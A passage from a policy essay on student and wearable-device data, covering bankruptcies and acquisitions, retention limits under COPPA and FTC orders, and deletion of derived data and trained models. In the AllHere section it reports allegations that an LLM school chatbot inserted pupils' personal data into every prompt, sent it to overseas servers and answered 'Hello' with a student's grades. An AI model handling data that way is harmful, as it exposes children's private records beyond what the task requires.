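The college-planning company ConnectEDU filed for bankruptcy in the same spring that inBloom closed. It held names, dates of birth, addresses and other information about many students, which could be valuable to a buyer. ConnectEDU had promised in its privacy policy to give users notice and a chance to delete their data before any sale of the company.

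In May 2014 Jessica Rich, then the head of consumer protection at the FTC, warned the bankruptcy court in a letter that selling the data without notifying users and letting them remove their data could be a deceptive practice under the FTC Act and could conflict with the Bankruptcy Code. The agency's concerns would largely disappear if the company took those steps or destroyed the data.

The objection depended on ConnectEDU's own promise. It would be much weaker against a company that reserves the right to transfer data when it is sold. The Bankruptcy Code similarly restricts sales of personal information only when they would violate a company's stated policy, and a court may appoint an ombudsman to advise on the privacy effects. But the Code defines personal information as what individuals provide to obtain a product or service for personal, family or household use. That definition covers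 a wearer's email address but almost certainly not the voice of someone sitting beside the wearer.

### AllHere and the Los Angeles chatbot

AllHere was a small company that had mostly sold schools a text-messaging service to reduce absences. It won a contract worth about $6 million to build a chatbot for the Los Angeles Unified School District. The chatbot, an animated sun named Ed, launched in March 2024. Students and parents could ask it about grades, tests and attendance, and it was supposed to bring together dozens of the district's digital tools.

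Ed required a form of pooling. Keierleber (2024) reports in *Whistleblower* that the contract called for Ed to connect to the district's special education system and to a central store of data on attendance, grades and demographics. The district later said there had been no "direct integration" with the central store, although the contract called for the two to "seamlessly integrate".

In June 2024 AllHere furloughed most of its roughly 50 employees, and the district switched off the chatbot. Chris Whiteley, a former senior director of software engineering whom AllHere had laid off that April, alleged that the company had been mishandling pupils' data. According to Whiteley:

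- the software put pupils' personal information into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant
- it shared those prompts unnecessarily with other companies, which logged the data
- seven out of eight requests went to servers overseas

Source code that Whiteley gave to the news site The 74 showed prompts going to a Microsoft AI service on foreign servers. In one test, the chatbot answered the message "Hello" with a student's grades and progress toward graduation. Whiteley said that when a parent asked about one child, the software would also process data about every other child in the household (Keierleber, 2024, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*).

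The code makes parts of this account credible, but no public finding has settled it. AllHere denied the allegations, according to comments by then-superintendent Alberto Carvalho published in LA School Report. The district's inspector general opened an inquiry and interviewed Whiteley. The district said its contract barred AllHere from storing student data outside the United States without written consent, and Whiteley told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the overseas processing broke the contract. Software can therefore violate a sensible contract rule if nobody at the district checks where the data goes.

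Los Angeles had better protection than ConnectEDU's users in one respect. Young (2024, *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?*) obtained the contract, which made all project data the district's exclusive property and required AllHere to delete pupils' information on the district's request. The district said the same protections would apply whatever happened to the company. With such an ownership clause, creditors should have no claim to the data.

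However, deleting data takes staff who know where the copies are. AllHere's technology chief told the Los Angeles Times that only "a very small team" had stayed on, mainly to keep the service running and help with the transition. Copies might also remain with the other companies that Whiteley said had logged the prompts. In Young's article, Rob Nelson of the University of Pennsylvania worried about a breach or deliberate misuse by an employee. A failing company has less money to prevent breaches, and its remaining staff have less to lose by misusing data.

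AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September. In November 2024 prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). They allege that Smith-Griffin took nearly $10 million from investors by lying about the company's revenue. The case is not about pupils' data. Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin* lists an April 2025 letter describing talks to resolve the case. Smith-Griffin has pleaded not guilty, and Education Week (2026) reported in March that at least one person associated with AllHere's dealings was cooperating with prosecutors.

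The investigation reached the district's leadership in February 2026, when the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, along with a Florida property that reportedly belonged to Debra Kerr, who had worked with AllHere (Fortune, 2026). Carvalho resigned on June 21. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that he has denied wrongdoing and that prosecutors had not charged him at the time. Neither a conviction nor an acquittal in the fraud case would establish whether the chatbot misused pupils' data.

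### What happened to wearables' data

Young companies make many of the devices that listen all day, and these companies often fail or sell themselves to larger ones. Three early makers of AI wearables were sold or shut down within a year.

Humane made a pin with a camera and microphone that people wore on their clothes. In February 2025 it announced the sale of most of its assets to HP for $116 million and told customers that the pins would stop working properly in ten days. Customers could download their photos, videos and notes until then. Humane said it would permanently delete any remaining customer data. Users lost a product that had cost hundreds of dollars, but their recordings did not pass to HP.

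Amazon agreed in July 2025 to buy Bee, which makes a wristband that transcribes conversations. Bee continued as a product, and its users' data came under the control of a much larger company with shops, speakers and an advertising business. Bee discarded audio after transcribing it, but the transcripts and summaries derived from it are the data a new owner could use most easily.

Meta's purchase of Limitless in December 2025 shows how much the outcome can depend on where a user lives. Limitless sold the Pendant, a wearable microphone that records and transcribes conversations. According to the company's notice, *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* (Siroker, 2025), it stopped selling the device but promised to support existing customers through 2026 and dropped their subscription fee. To continue, customers had to accept a new privacy policy and terms of service. They could export or delete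 their data at any time.

On December 5, 2025, Limitless ended its service in Brazil, China, the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Users there had two weeks to download their transcripts and other information, after which the company would permanently delete their accounts and everything in them. Limitless also ended Rewind, its app for recording computer activity, by disabling all screen and audio capture from December 19.

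The notice is less clear about a customer in the United States who ignored it. Siroker wrote that users' data would "remain safe" whether or not they kept using the Pendant. That suggests Limitless would keep the data of someone who stopped using the device and did not agree to the new terms, but the notice does not specify for how long or for what purposes. It also sets no minimum age.

Europeans who missed the notice lost their archives, while the archives of Americans who missed it probably stayed with the company, which Meta now owned. Many users would prefer to have their archives kept, since they paid for a device to help them remember. But a friend whose confidences the Pendant had transcribed would be better off with the archive gone. The friend had no account through which to export or delete anything, and may have known about the Pendant without expecting Meta to own its maker.

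### Which rules would work on a sale

When a sensing agent's vendor changes owners, rules could require the vendor to delete data unless the user asks to keep it, require the new owner to seek fresh consent, or give users a chance to export their data before the service closes.

| Rule on its own | User who reads the notice | User who misses it | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by default | Can choose to keep the archive | Loses the archive | Benefits unless the user keeps the archive |
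| Fresh consent | Can accept or refuse the new terms | Depends on what silence means | Depends on the user's choice |
| Export before closure | Gets a copy | Gets no copy | Gains nothing and may appear in another copy |

Deletion by default is the only one of these rules that protects bystanders without anyone having to act. The most serious objection is that it could destroy data a user depends on. A person with memory loss may rely on years of notes about family and medical appointments, and may also be the user most likely to overlook an email about the deletion. Ten days' or two weeks' notice is too short for them. A notice period of about 90 days, with reminders on the device and to a caregiver the user has named, would prevent most accidental losses.

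If companies cannot sell their customers' data, they may attract lower offers, so fewer of them would find a buyer and more devices would stop working. But HP paid $116 million for Humane's assets without getting its customers' recordings, and buyers often want the engineers, patents and software. If the recordings are what makes a company worth buying, users have even more reason to want a say.

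Fresh consent is often weak protection. Limitless's customers had already paid for their Pendants when the new terms arrived, so refusing meant losing the use of something they owned. A fairer rule would let users who reject new terms keep their stored data under the old ones or take it elsewhere. California's SOPIPA is a useful model because it lets a company acquire a vendor along with its pupils' data only if the buyer stays bound by the law's limits on the data the vendor had already collected.

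The same principle should cover a wearable vendor's promises. If the vendor promised never to train models on conversations, a company that buys the vendor should have to honor that promise for every conversation recorded before the sale. The user could later agree to new uses of their own speech, but could not release the buyer from promises that protected other people.

Export mostly benefits users. It also creates a second copy of all the bystanders' words, perhaps on an unprotected laptop. That is tolerable because the user already had access to those words. But it makes little sense for a vendor to offer export as its answer to privacy concerns while keeping the original.

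The best arrangement would combine parts of all three. Once a sale is announced, the vendor would offer an export and ask each user whether to keep, move or delete the archive. Until the user answered, the buyer could store the data but not search it, train on it or join it to its other records. At the end of the notice period, the vendor would delete any data that no one had asked to keep. These rules should apply whenever control of a company changes, because a buyer that acquires all the company's shares can control the data without any formal transfer between companies.

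Insolvency is harder to handle, since a company may run out of money before the 90 days are over. Edmodo had closed its American service before the FTC's order arrived, and a penalty has little effect on a company that can't pay it. Regulators could require vendors of all-day recording devices to set aside enough money for a few months of secure storage and a final deletion, as some mining companies must pay in advance to clean up their sites. This would add to a start-up's costs, but storing text for 90 days is cheap, and a vendor that keeps little data would have to set aside less. If the money still ran out, the court should order the recordings destroyed before allowing the sale of anything that held them.

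## How long data may be kept

The retention period is the time between when an item is collected and when it must be deleted. A law can set it as a number, such as 30 days, or as a standard, such as "as long as reasonably necessary".

A fixed time limit is easy to check, since anyone who finds a 31-day-old recording knows that the company broke a 30-day rule. But 30 days may be too long to keep a stranger's conversation and too short for a pupil's science project. A standard such as "as long as necessary" can fit both, but the company interprets it first, and a company that wants to keep the data may decide that all of it is necessary. The Edmodo order combines a limit with a standard by requiring both a reason for keeping each kind of data and deletion within a year.

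The effect of a retention limit also depends on when the period starts. A school app might promise to delete data two years after a pupil last uses the app, which is reasonable because pupils leave. If someone wore a sensing agent for 20 years under the same promise, no data would be deleted until year 22, not even remarks that other people made on the first day. For sensing agents, the period should start when each piece of data is recorded.

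### What the COPPA Rule requires

Under Section 312.10 of the COPPA Rule (eCFR, *Data retention and deletion requirements*), a company that collects information online from a child may keep it only while the specific purposes behind the collection make this "reasonably necessary". The company must then delete the information securely, and it may not keep it indefinitely. Its online privacy notice must include a written retention policy that gives the purposes for collecting the data, the business need for keeping it, and a deletion timeframe, which the company chooses.

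The 2025 amendments added the ban on indefinite retention and the requirement for a written policy. Since 2013 the rule had contained only the "reasonably necessary" standard. In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, Bedoya (2025), then an FTC commissioner, complained that a wave of companies claimed it was reasonably necessary to keep children's data forever. He listed five cases since 2022. In one, the FTC alleged that Microsoft had kept information about children who started but never finished creating an Xbox Live account. In another, Amazon had said it needed children's Alexa recordings to train its AI. Bedoya replied that a wish to improve algorithms does not override a legal ban on indefinite retention.

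Some commenters warned that without specific time limits, companies might read the rule as allowing them to keep data forever. The FTC responded by banning indefinite retention, but it set no number of days because it wanted companies to have flexibility to meet different business needs. A company may, for instance, keep data for a fixed time after a child last uses a service or after a subscription ends, if its policy explains why. The FTC granted neither Epic Games' request to keep players' scores and purchases indefinitely nor another commenter's request for an exception for products with lifetime subscriptions.

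The retention timeframe has to be specific. The advertising trade group IAB asked the FTC to accept a general statement of retention times, arguing that a detailed policy would be a burden. The FTC refused, and estimated that the work would take about 10 hours per company. In *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*, a law firm's guide, Newby, Razmazma and colleagues advise that neither "for as long as necessary" nor a link from the privacy notice to a separate policy is enough. Their example of a period the FTC considered too long is the three years that Kurbo, a weight-management app, allegedly kept children's data, whether or not the account was active.

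The rule's main weakness is that the retention period depends on purposes the company chooses. The FTC's draft would have barred companies from keeping data for a "secondary purpose". Commenters found this confusing, so the agency dropped the phrase and explained that a company may have several purposes, including improving its service and personalizing content, as long as it discloses them. EPIC wanted the rule to require that retention be proportionate as well as necessary, but the FTC thought its existing limits were sufficient. A company that wants to keep data longer can therefore choose a longer-lasting purpose. The maker of a sensing agent could justify keeping data for decades to help someone remember their life, so a standard for such products needs a fixed maximum retention period.

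### The Illuminate breach

Illuminate Education sells schools software for taking attendance, giving tests, screening for learning disabilities and tracking pupils' behavior. It has said more than 17 million students rely on its products. In January 2020 a security firm it had hired found weak passwords, outdated software and poor control over who could access its systems, and gave Illuminate an overall grade of C. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, when the firm did its next assessment in February 2021, it found that Illuminate still had not fixed the problems with passwords and access.

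On December 27, 2021, a hacker got into Illuminate's systems with the credentials of an employee who had left in April 2018, which nobody had disabled. The hacker went undetected for 13 days, until several of the company's websites stopped working. The hacker copied 787 database backups containing unencrypted information on more than 10.1 million students. Depending on the student, this could include disabilities, special education needs, disciplinary incidents and whether they were homeless or in foster care. Illuminate paid a ransom, but the hacker did not return all the data, and the company could not confirm that it had been deleted or that no copies had been made.

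Encryption and a canceled password might have prevented the breach, but Illuminate should not have had some of the data in the first place. The backups included records from about 2011 to 2013 that belonged to a New York district that was no longer a customer, and records from an Illinois district that had never used the product. By 2021 Illuminate knew that, because it had no retention limits, it had kept data its contracts required it to delete. It adopted a retention policy in March 2022, two months after the breach.

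Illuminate's poor records of the data it held also delayed its breach notices. Its own procedure called for notice within 72 hours of determining that a breach had occurred, but it sent the first notices between March and July 2022. In October 2023, nearly two years after the breach, it identified almost 387,000 more affected current and former students. The FTC attributed part of the problem to the lack of a proper inventory of the data. A company also needs such an inventory to delete data on time.

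Three states settled with Illuminate in November 2025 for a total of $5.1 million, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). Illuminate must also keep an inventory of its data, limit retention to specific purposes and establish a right to delete data. New York received $1.7 million for 1.7 million affected students, or $1 each. Connecticut received $150,000 for 28,610 students, or about $5 each. California received $3.25 million, which is about $1 or $7.50 per student, because the announcement gives the number of affected Californians as 3 million in one place and "more than 434,000" in another.

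### What changed in the FTC's order

In December 2025, the FTC published a draft consent order requiring Illuminate to delete data it did not need, publish a retention schedule and improve its security. EPIC (2026) supported the case but raised four objections to the deletion requirement. When the FTC approved the final order on June 5, 2026, it answered the objections in letters to commenters.

| EPIC's objection to the draft | Result in the final order |
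|---|---|
| Illuminate could keep any data held "in connection with" its services, which might cover advertising | It may keep only data reasonably necessary to provide services under its contracts |
| The draft limited retention but not collection or use | The same limit now covers collecting and processing data |
| Customers could cancel the deletion duty through a contract or instruction | The exception remains |
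| The duty might end after 90 days | The FTC says that the deletion duty and the retention schedule, read together, create a continuing obligation |

The FTC also revised the requirements for the schedule. Under its *Decision and Order*, Illuminate must publish its purposes and specific business needs for keeping data, along with a deletion deadline no later than those needs require. The schedule also applies to the data of former customers, such as the New York district. The law firm Alston & Bird considers the explicit limit on collecting and processing data the notable change from the draft. EPIC welcomed the final version in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) and said it included many of the group's recommendations.

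EPIC's third objection matters most for sensing agents. The FTC kept the customer exception to accommodate the daily needs of schools, which have good reasons to keep some records. A former pupil may need a transcript 15 years later to apply for a job. The school is also a public body that answers to the families whose data it keeps. But if a law on sensing agents copied this exception, the customer would be the wearer, who could tell the vendor to keep a colleague's remarks forever and does not answer to that colleague as a school answers to families.

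Illuminate, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, paid no federal fine. The FTC explained that it cannot seek civil penalties for a first violation of the law on unfair and deceptive practices, though it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. The order therefore does more to control Illuminate's future conduct than to deter other vendors from keeping old data.

### PowerSchool and former pupils

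PowerSchool sells student information systems, the databases in which schools keep their main records on each pupil. In December 2024, a hacker used stolen credentials to enter the company's customer support portal and copy data from these systems. The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* reports that the breach affected 62.4 million students, 9.5 million teachers, and about 6,500 of the company's 18,000 school and district customers. Later reports on the litigation give a total of roughly 50 million people.

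The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario received breach reports from 20 school boards and the province's education ministry, and found that the hacker had taken data on current and former students, their parents, and current and former staff. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) reported that the data included medical information and Social Insurance Numbers in some parts of the country.

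Newfoundland and Labrador provides the clearest example of unnecessary retention. The hacker took the public health insurance numbers of 244,917 current and former students. In *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026), the province's privacy commissioner concluded that the education department had no legal authority to collect or keep those numbers, and recommended that it stop collecting them and permanently remove the ones it had. Better security at PowerSchool might have prevented the theft, but the numbers could not have been stolen from its database if they had not been stored there.

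A school district that keeps old records can come to hold data on more former pupils than current ones. Suppose a district always has 10,000 pupils spread evenly over 13 grades, so about 770 leave each year. If it keeps their full records for 20 years, it also holds records on about 15,400 former pupils, who would make up more than 60% of the people exposed in a breach. Keeping only a short transcript for each former pupil would protect most of their sensitive data and still let them prove their grades.

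FIPA's *School boards caught unprepared in mass student data breach* reports that after PowerSchool paid a ransom, the hacker demanded money from school boards, including those in Toronto and nearby Peel Region. Like Illuminate, PowerSchool could not regain control of the data by paying.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner ended an investigation in July 2025 after PowerSchool promised further security measures. The company faces more serious legal trouble in the United States, where Texas has sued it. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* alleges that PowerSchool misled schools about its security for years. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a large group of lawsuits against PowerSchool and its majority owner, the investment firm Bain Capital. Grande (2026) reports in *PowerSchool, Bain Can't Skirt MDL Over Student Data Breach* that the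 judge found Bain was more involved in the company's cybersecurity than an ordinary investor would be. Days later the judge let negligence claims proceed against Movate, a PowerSchool contractor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). These rulings allow the cases to continue but do not decide them.

### How retention adds up

If a device captures items at a steady rate and deletes each one on schedule, the number it holds settles at a constant level:

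items held = items captured per day × days kept

Glasses that take a photo every five seconds, much like the prototype Meta was reportedly testing, would take 11,520 photos in a 16-hour day. VisionClaw, which sends about one image a second, would produce about five times as many if someone ran it for that long.

Deletion also limits how long each photo is at risk. The last column of the table gives the chance that a particular photo will be caught in a breach before its deletion date, assuming that the photo storage has a 2% chance of a complete breach each year.

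| Days kept | Photos held | Chance that a given photo is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,520 | 0.005% |
| 7 | 80,640 | 0.04% |
| 30 | 345,600 | 0.16% |
| 365 | 4.2 million | 2% |
| 3,650 | 42 million | 18% |

A stranger who appears in one photo is about 50 times less likely to be exposed in a breach if the photo is kept for a week rather than a year. This assumes a 2% breach rate, but the ratio would be much the same at any low rate.

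A hacker who stays in the system can get more than the table suggests. The hacker who broke into Illuminate was there for 13 days. In the same time, with a store of photos that had a seven-day limit, they could have copied the week of photos already there plus each new day's photos, about 20 days' worth in all. A short limit still helps a great deal, because under a one-year limit they could have copied 378 days' worth.

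The formula stops working when users save things permanently. If the wearer saved 1% of the photos, the saved collection would grow by about 115 photos a day. After 700 days it would be larger than the rolling week of unsaved photos, and would keep growing. A seven-day limit on unsaved material is therefore a poor guide to the size of an archive that someone has used for years.

Having few summaries is not a good reason to keep them for years. A device that wrote 20 summaries a day would produce only 7,300 a year, compared with 4.2 million photos. But most of the photos would show walls, screens and pavements, while the summaries would cover the year's conversations in a form that anyone could search in seconds.

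### What current devices keep

Apple publishes separate limits for different stages of processing on its watches. The table uses the terms on Apple's support page.

| Material | Published limit |
|---|---|
| Audio in the protected buffer | Deleted immediately after processing |
| Live Rewind's text of the last 15 seconds | Disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims |
| Data sent to Private Cloud Compute | Not stored after the request |
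| Siri Recap summaries | Can be set to delete automatically after up to seven days |
| Saved summaries and text | No limit, until the user deletes them |

These limits are short, and they get longer as the material becomes more condensed. But Apple is inconsistent about what happens to summaries if the user does nothing. It promises in a heading on the page that data "auto-deletes if you take no action", but states beneath it only that summaries "can be set" to delete automatically. A user who never opens the settings should be able to tell which is true.

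Meta has kept some voice data for much longer. Its April 2025 voice privacy notice allowed it to store recordings and transcripts of people's requests to its glasses for up to a year to improve its products, unless the user deleted them. A request usually begins with a wake phrase, so these recordings cover far less of the day than Siri Recap does, though they may include people talking in the background. The super sensing prototype would discard the images and audio, so the important question would be how long Meta kept the text analysis.

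Other products, such as Bee's wristband and Apple's Myna, also keep the text but not the audio. A buyer who compares only how long companies keep recordings would miss how long they keep the text. Vendors should have to publish a time limit for every stage of storage, including search indexes and saved items.

The COPPA Rule would probably not stop a company from keeping even children's recordings for a year if it disclosed product improvement as a purpose and could show that it needed them that long. But the FTC is much stricter about when a company can avoid COPPA's notice and consent requirements. A company whose software automatically strips personal information from children's messages can avoid them only if the software deletes the information in real time, without storing it for any length of time. A buffer that holds speech for 15 seconds in case the wearer wants it would not meet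 that standard. Fifteen seconds is a good limit for a buffer, but it is still a retention period, and companies should publish it as one.

### The case for a long memory

People forget things that turn out to matter, and usually can't tell in advance which ones will. A user may want to know what a mechanic recommended last winter, or the name of the neighbor's son, and a device that deletes everything after a week couldn't tell them either one.

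Health is another reason to keep data. Some illnesses develop so slowly that nobody notices a change from one month to the next. If a woman's speech slows over three years, her doctor may want to compare how she talks now with how she talked then. The device could keep a daily measurement of her speaking speed and delete the speech itself. A future test might look for something the device did not measure, so she could also save a one-minute recording of herself reading aloud each month. These recordings would give her doctor plenty to compare and would contain nobody else's voice.

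Short retention can delete evidence before people know they need it, which tends to favor the person who lies about what was said. This is the hardest objection to answer. A landlord might promise in March to repair the heating before winter and deny it in November, but the tenant would have had no reason to save the conversation at the time. Someone with a threatening former partner may see the pattern only after several incidents, when the earliest recordings have already expired.

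But an archive gives its owner power too. The tenant can choose which conversations to produce and leave out the rest, while the landlord has no copy. The archive can also hurt its owner, since the other side in a divorce might demand years of it. Summaries may not settle much because they can be inaccurate, and in a serious dispute exact words are far more useful than a large collection of summaries.

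When a device keeps data for a long time, the user gets most of the benefit and can weigh it against their own risk. Bystanders share the risk but get almost none of the benefit. A landlord who made the user a promise has a weak claim to have it deleted, while a colleague who mentioned her operation at lunch has a much stronger one. The device can't reliably tell these conversations apart. This is a good reason to delete most data by default and let users deliberately keep what they need.

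### Testing a tiered schedule

A tiered schedule sets different limits for different kinds of material. One possible version for the glasses described above assumes that each day the agent writes 20 summaries and the user saves two items.

| Material | Limit | Items held after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Photos, audio and full transcripts | One day at most, and less where possible | 11,520 photos |
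| Summaries | 30 days | 600 |
| Items the user saves | Until the user deletes them | 730 |

Transcripts count as raw capture because they contain people's exact words. Software can usually delete audio right after transcribing it, as Apple's design shows. Keeping everything for a year would leave the user with 4.2 million photos and 7,300 summaries.

The next table tests the schedule on four requests, assuming that the device captured the relevant moment and summarized it accurately.

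| Request | Everything kept 7 days | Everything kept a year | Tiered schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did I put my keys this morning? | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| What did the dentist advise three weeks ago? | Lost unless saved | Answered | Answered |
| Which restaurant did my friend recommend four months ago? | Lost unless saved | Answered | Lost unless saved |
| What exactly did my landlord promise eight months ago? | Lost unless saved | Answered | Lost unless saved |

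The tiered schedule can meet one more of these requests than the seven-day rule, while keeping about a seventh as many photos. It still fails on the last two. Deleting months of other people's conversations is well worth losing the restaurant, since the user can ask the friend again, but losing the landlord's promise is more serious.

Two features would reduce that loss. The agent could detect when someone makes a promise or gives medical instructions and ask that evening whether the user wants to save it. It could also offer a hold that stops conversations with one person from being deleted for a few months at a time. Someone receiving threats could turn it on after the first incident and keep the exact words of every later one, though the hold could not recover anything already deleted. The Illuminate order makes a similar exception for evidence in pending litigation. A jealous partner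 might misuse a hold to build a file on someone, so it should cover only conversations the user takes part in and expire unless the user renews it.

Saving is also the easiest way around the schedule. If a vendor offered a "save everything" switch and most users turned it on during setup, the 30-day limit would protect few users. Users should have to choose individual items or conversations to save. Facts that the agent extracts from a summary and puts in its long-term memory should expire with the summary unless the user saves them as well.

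A limit of one year from capture, as in the Edmodo order, would be sensible for saved items that the vendor can read, since the vendor might search them, lose them in a breach or have to hand them over. Users who wanted to keep items longer could move them to storage that only they can open. Some may object to any limit because people have always kept diaries and letters for life, and few of us think the law should make them destroy the pages about their friends. This objection is persuasive when only the user can open the archive, as with Apple's end-to-end encrypted summaries, but much weaker when the vendor can read it too.

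The 30-day limit for summaries is a judgment and may be wrong. It is long enough to cover a monthly meeting or a follow-up appointment, but Apple offers no more than seven days for unsaved summaries, and users may find that enough. Vendors could check by measuring how old summaries are when users ask about them, without recording the questions. If 95% of requests concerned the past two weeks, keeping everyone's summaries for a year would be hard to justify. Under a rule like COPPA's, these figures would also be the natural evidence of a business need to keep the summaries.

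But averages can hide people with unusual needs. Someone with memory loss, for instance, may not remember to save anything. They should be able to choose a longer period for summaries of conversations with family members and caregivers who have agreed to it, while everyone else's words expire after 30 days.

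## Deleting summaries, memories and trained models

A retention limit protects people only if the vendor's software deletes the data when the limit is reached, and "delete" can mean several things. Suppose the colleague who mentioned her March operation at lunch asks the wearer to delete that conversation. Deleting the file would remove the recording. Deleting everything derived from it would also remove the transcript, the summary, the search entry and any inference that she is ill. If the vendor had trained a model on the conversation, a complete deletion would also remove the conversation's effect on the model's weights, the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model produces.

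Deleting a file is easy, but to delete everything derived from it, the vendor must know what its software made from the file and where the results went. If a model was trained on any of this data, removing the effect may mean training the model again. Users can rarely tell from a delete button which of these it does.

### What Alexa kept after parents deleted it

In May 2018 Amazon launched the Echo Dot Kids Edition, a children's smart speaker that runs its voice assistant, Alexa. A year later, child advocates asked the FTC to investigate. They had filmed a child asking the speaker to remember some facts, including her walnut allergy. An adult then tried to delete everything, but when the child asked what Alexa remembered, it still mentioned the walnuts. According to The Western Journal, Consumer Reports found that the speaker also remembered a deleted birth date and the color of a dog, although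 the researchers could delete data from the regular version. Amazon said the children's speaker complied with COPPA.

The Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf in May 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Alexa saved each request as an audio file and a transcript. By default Amazon kept both forever, even if the family had stopped using the account years earlier. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own profiles, which linked their recordings to their name, birth date and gender.

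Amazon told parents they could delete the recordings at any time, but until mid-2019 it deleted only the audio. It kept the transcripts in other data stores, where it could use them to improve its products. The play button and the text disappeared from the parent's screen, so parents could not see that anything remained. The complaint also alleged that for about a year 30,000 employees could access users' voice recordings, and that roughly half of them had no business need to.

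Location data from the Alexa app had a similar problem. Amazon discovered in February 2018 that users' deletion requests had not removed copies in secondary storage. It wrongly treated the problem as fixed that October, took corrective action in September 2019 and kept finding further errors until early 2022. Amazon had a motive to keep this data, since employees regularly used it to improve Alexa. But its repeated failures to fix the problem suggest that it had also lost track of the copies, which could happen to any vendor with a complicated system.

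### The FTC's answer on product improvement

Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's recordings forever: to respond to their requests, to let parents review them and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC answered that responding takes only a few seconds, and that neither parental review nor product improvement requires keeping recordings indefinitely. It acknowledged that the recordings were valuable for training, because children speak differently from adults.

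This answer is enough to reject a claim to keep data forever, but it does not establish how long Amazon could have kept it for training. Samuel Levine, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, went further in the FTC's announcement, saying that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". His statement still does not rule out training on data kept for a limited time.

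Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, and a federal court later entered the order, according to the Department of Justice. The complaint put Amazon's annual revenue at more than $380 billion, so the penalty was equal to about 35 minutes of revenue. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), as proposed, Amazon must:

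- find children's profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete their personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child uses the profile again
- delete voice and location data, including full transcripts, when users request it
- explain publicly why it keeps such data and how people can have it deleted
- run a privacy program for location data for 20 years

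Amazon also may not use deleted information to create or improve any "data product", a term that covers models, inferences and other derived data. But this ban does not limit its use of data products made before it processed the deletion. Amazon could therefore keep speech models that children's recordings had helped to train, and could arguably keep using some inferences drawn from recordings it had deleted. A sensing agent mainly produces derived data, so the same exception would defeat much of the purpose of deletion.

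The complaint noted that customers could not tell whether Amazon had fully carried out a deletion. Amazon said in response to the settlement that it continuously audits and improves its deletion controls. That may be true, but it is still only a promise, and a parent looking at an empty screen in 2018 would also have had only a promise that the data was gone.

### Everalbum's face recognition models

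The FTC had already ordered other companies to destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data. This remedy is called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement.

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. According to the FTC's analysis of the case in the Federal Register (2021), Everalbum claimed in a help article that face recognition was off unless users enabled it. For most users it was on by default, and until April 2019 they had no setting to turn it off. Everalbum also used images from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, some of which it sold to businesses under the Paravision brand. The company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but allegedly kept them indefinitely.

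The final 2021 settlement did not fine Everalbum, but gave it 30 days to delete photos and videos from deactivated accounts. The company had 90 days to delete what it had made with users' photos. This covered face embeddings (numerical descriptions of a face) for anyone who had not expressly consented to them, and any models and algorithms developed wholly or partly with the photos.

Everalbum, which renamed itself Paravision that September, had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to give the FTC the documents it needed to monitor compliance. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to publish the company's compliance report, and the agency agreed, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. The compliance report covers the deletions in one sentence, in which Paravision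 confirms that it submitted the sworn statements on time. Lying to the FTC would have been risky, but an outside reader cannot tell which models the company destroyed or how it identified them.

Paravision had shut down the Ever app in September 2020, before the order. The company survived the loss of its models and continued to sell face recognition. It said this software was among the highest-ranked in the world and was trained only on other images, such as public datasets and photographs of consenting employees. It may still have benefited from the original data, since its engineers would remember which designs had worked.

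### Kurbo, where no one had identified a model

Kurbo, a subsidiary of the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, offered children as young as eight a weight-loss app that recorded their food, activity and weight. The FTC alleged that Kurbo had collected this data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and that its sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13. Hundreds of users who did so later changed their profiles to show they were younger, but kept their access until FTC staff contacted the company.

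The 2022 settlement required the companies to pay a $1.5 million penalty, destroy data collected without parental consent, and keep new data for no more than one year after a child's last use. They also had to destroy any models or algorithms developed with children's data. This was the first time the FTC had required model deletion under COPPA, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The later Edmodo order included a similar term.

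Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's commentary, notes that the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithm on the data, and nobody had identified a model to delete. The companies still had to swear that they had destroyed any that existed. If they had built none, the requirement was almost no burden. But the public could not tell whether the companies had built no model or had overlooked one, because the order did not require them to publish a list of what they had checked.

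### Whether companies should have to delete models

Deleting a model trained on unlawfully used data takes away what the company gained by breaking the law, which a fine may not do. Suppose a vendor would have to pay $50 million for recordings made with consent, but instead uses its customers' conversations unlawfully and pays a $25 million fine. It still saves $25 million, and more if regulators catch only some violations.

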